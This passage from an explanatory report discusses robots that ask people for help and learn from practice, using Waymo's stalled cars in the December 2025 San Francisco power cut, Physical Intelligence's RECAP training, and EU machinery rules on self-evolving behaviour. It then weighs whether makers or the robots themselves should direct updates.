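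Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) addressed this last condition in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. Their robot samples ten possible movement sequences, predicts their outcomes with a learned model of the world and has a vision-language model describe those outcomes. The vision-language model picks the descriptions that fit the instruction, or "none of the above". If several fit, the robot asks what the person meant. If none fits, it asks the person to steer it by remote control, and a small added network later learns from these corrections.

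In a test with a cup and two bins, people had to help on 6% of steps with Yuan and colleagues' method. They helped on 10% when a person watched and stepped in whenever they chose, and on 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several copies of its network disagreed. After the robot had learned from the corrections, Yuan and colleagues recalibrated it because the old cut-off had been set for its earlier behaviour. Liu and colleagues also had to run new trials each time they added corrections to their robot's store of demonstrations, although its weights never changed.

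Robots that ask for help can still need a lot of it. Liu and colleagues set a target success rate for each of 12 combinations of model and task group, and their robots reached it in 11. But on the longest tasks, one model needed help on 66% of steps to succeed in 42.7% of attempts, so the person helping would practically be operating the robot. *CoFineLLM* (2025) reduces the number of questions by accounting for conformal prediction when training the language model, so that fewer wrong options remain after filtering.

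### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, according to Fortune (2025). Many traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the street or in the middle of junctions.

The cars' rule for dark traffic lights was to treat the junction as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But sometimes a car requested confirmation from a remote worker before proceeding, and waited for an answer. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller outages.

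According to the filing to the commission, lights began to fail at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above normal and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

Such a system can fail quickly when requests arrive faster than people can answer them. If remote workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 15 arrive, the queue grows by 5 a minute. After half an hour, 150 requests are waiting and a new one takes 15 minutes to reach the front. The calculation behind KnowNo doesn't account for queues, because it treats each question separately and assumes that somebody answers.

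Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car eventually drove on by itself in over 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it in the rest, fewer than 64. Waymo points out that the count includes stops for ordinary traffic and other causes. It knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved themselves. *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (Axios, 2026) reports that a company representative told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". At a later city hearing, Waymo also said that the surge had delayed answers on its hotline for emergency workers, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

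Stopping is therefore not always safe. One car waiting at a junction is a nuisance, but dozens can block a road that a fire engine needs. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, noted that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other, which is hard to resolve if the company treats each car as independent.

Waymo's repair changed the cars' representation. The company can now mark a region as having a blackout, which lets the cars distinguish one broken light from a city without power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) reports that, according to a Waymo manager, cars in such a region no longer need to send requests about dark lights. Waymo also added an internal alert for sudden surges in requests.

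This is a reason to leave updates to the makers. One car detects only a few dark traffic lights, whereas the company can see the pattern across hundreds of cars and correct them all together. Waymo was installing updates within days. But these updates came after the failure, and the next emergency may be different. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes the computer engineer Philip Koopman, who wants regulators to demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. Waymo told the commission that the outage raised no safety issue that needed new rules.

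### Retraining robots on their own work

Waymo's engineers knew what to change, but it is often easier to let a robot practise and then train its network on the results. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe such a method, RECAP, in the paper that introduced $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a VLA model from the company Physical Intelligence.

The developers take a broadly trained model and train it on demonstrations of one task. Robots then attempt the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. During some attempts, an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A second network, the value function, learns from all these recordings to predict how many steps remain until the task is complete.

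Let $V(o_t)$ be minus the predicted number of remaining steps, and let each step cost 1, so that $r = -1$. The advantage of the next $N$ steps is

$$A_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{t+N-1} r_{t'} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t).$$

Suppose the network predicts that 100 steps remain and, ten steps later, that 80 remain. The advantage is $-10 - 80 + 100 = 10$, so the robot saved ten steps. If the second prediction is 95 instead, the advantage is −5 and the robot lost five steps. The developers label each action positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise, then train the model on both kinds. In use, the robot always receives the label "positive", which steers it towards the kind of action that brought success sooner.

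Actions from human corrections always count as positive. Amin and colleagues found corrections useful for fixing large mistakes and for showing the robot something it wouldn't have tried. They were less useful for subtle qualities such as speed, because a person taking over disrupts the movement and even experts correct inconsistently. The robot's own practice was better for improving those qualities.

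| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | 50% more items folded per hour |
| Assemble boxes | 600 unaided attempts, 360 with corrections | twice as many boxes per hour |
| Fold a T-shirt with the collar up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

The final models succeeded in over 90% of attempts on every task except folding varied laundry, where they were tested on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items. A robot also made espresso for 13 hours without a break. But after the first round of practice, the robots assembled boxes more slowly than before. A robot that installed its own updates would have started using this slower version, whereas a maker who tests each version can hold it back.

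Amin and colleagues restarted each round of training from the broadly trained model, using all the recordings so far, to stop the model drifting over several rounds. This should also limit forgetting, and it is easier to do in a data centre than on a robot.

$\pi^*_{0.6}$ is good evidence that robots can learn a great deal from their own attempts, but people chose the tasks, judged the outcomes and reset the scene after each attempt. The robot explored mainly through random variation in its movements. Nobody tested whether it would have learned more by choosing what to practice.

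Developers have since extended this approach to more robots. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared their attempts and the human corrections they received. A single model trained on this experience reached an average success rate of 95% on eight tasks, including restocking groceries. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a method that improves a model shared by 96 robots, using the outcomes of their work and no further demonstrations or corrections from experts. This removes one of the main costs, expert labor, but people still assign the robots' tasks.

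Customers' robots can also supply training data. Physical Intelligence reports that including data from the robot company Weave in a model's broad training halved how often people had to step in per load of laundry. Physical Intelligence has also developed a faster method for delicate tasks, which trains a small network alongside the large one and needs only minutes or hours of practice.

### Self-evolving machines in EU law

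The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) contains rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Under its text as corrected in 2023, it is to replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027.

If a machine uses machine learning with such behaviour for a safety function, like stopping an arm when a person comes near, an independent body must assess that system before the machine goes on sale. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover the hazards from the machine's intended evolution that it can foresee at that time. The control system must keep the machine within its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. For software that performs safety functions, the machine must also record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

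These rules are hard to apply to self-directed development, though they don't forbid it. A robot that sets its own tasks has no obvious "defined task", and a manufacturer can hardly assess categories that the robot hasn't formed yet. The rules are much easier to apply to a robot that refines its grip within fixed limits, or to a frozen robot whose maker tests and documents each new version.

If someone modifies a machine in a way its manufacturer did not plan, and the change creates a danger that requires new protective measures, that person generally takes on the manufacturer's duties under the Regulation. A robot that modifies itself can't take on those duties, so its maker would have to show that the change was planned, or the law would have to assign responsibility in some other way.

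### Who should direct the changes

Testing provides the clearest argument for leaving updates to the makers. If 1,000 robots run the same version, about 3,000 trials are needed to show that the failure rate is below one in a thousand for all of them. If each robot has developed in its own way, the same assurance takes about three million trials, and the results no longer apply once the robots change again.

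A fleet also meets rare events far more often than any one robot does. Something that happens to a robot once in ten years happens about 100 times a year in a fleet of 1,000. A robot learning alone might never get a second chance to practise handling such an event.

Robots that run the same version also share its faults. A bad update can disable all of them on the same day, and if they all follow the same rule for when to ask for help, their requests can overwhelm the people who answer, as happened in San Francisco. Makers can reduce the risk from a bad update by installing it on a few robots before the rest. To address the risk of too many requests, they need to test the whole fleet, including the people who support it.

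If an engineer's repair costs $50,000 and fixes a fault that 1,000 robots share, it costs $50 per robot, but no company will spend $50,000 to help one robot open one family's unusual cupboard. A robot that learns in the home could solve this problem. It wouldn't need to choose what to learn, because a resident can correct it or show it how the cupboard opens.

Privacy is another reason to learn locally. Recordings from a household robot show the home and the people who live there, and central retraining depends on collecting them. Keeping the recordings on the robot protects the household's privacy, but other robots then can't learn from them. Here too, where a robot learns is separate from who directs its learning, since a family could choose what its robot practises without sending anything to the maker.

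The case for self-direction is strongest where nobody is close enough to teach the robot. A radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars, depending on the planets' positions, so a robot that starts to slip there can't get advice in time. Underwater robots usually communicate by sound, which travels at about 1,500 metres per second and carries little data. At a depth of 6 kilometres, a robot must wait at least 8 seconds for an answer from the surface, and it may be unable to send a clear picture of the problem.

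Engineers can't help a distant robot quickly, but they can usually still send it new software, as they do with spacecraft, and a robot that can safely stop can wait for the update. Self-direction would help most on a long mission with poor communication, where the robot keeps encountering things that its makers have never seen and can't reproduce. Such a robot is often the only one of its kind, so it can't learn from a fleet. But nobody can repair it either, so an experiment that goes wrong is far more serious than it would be in a laboratory.
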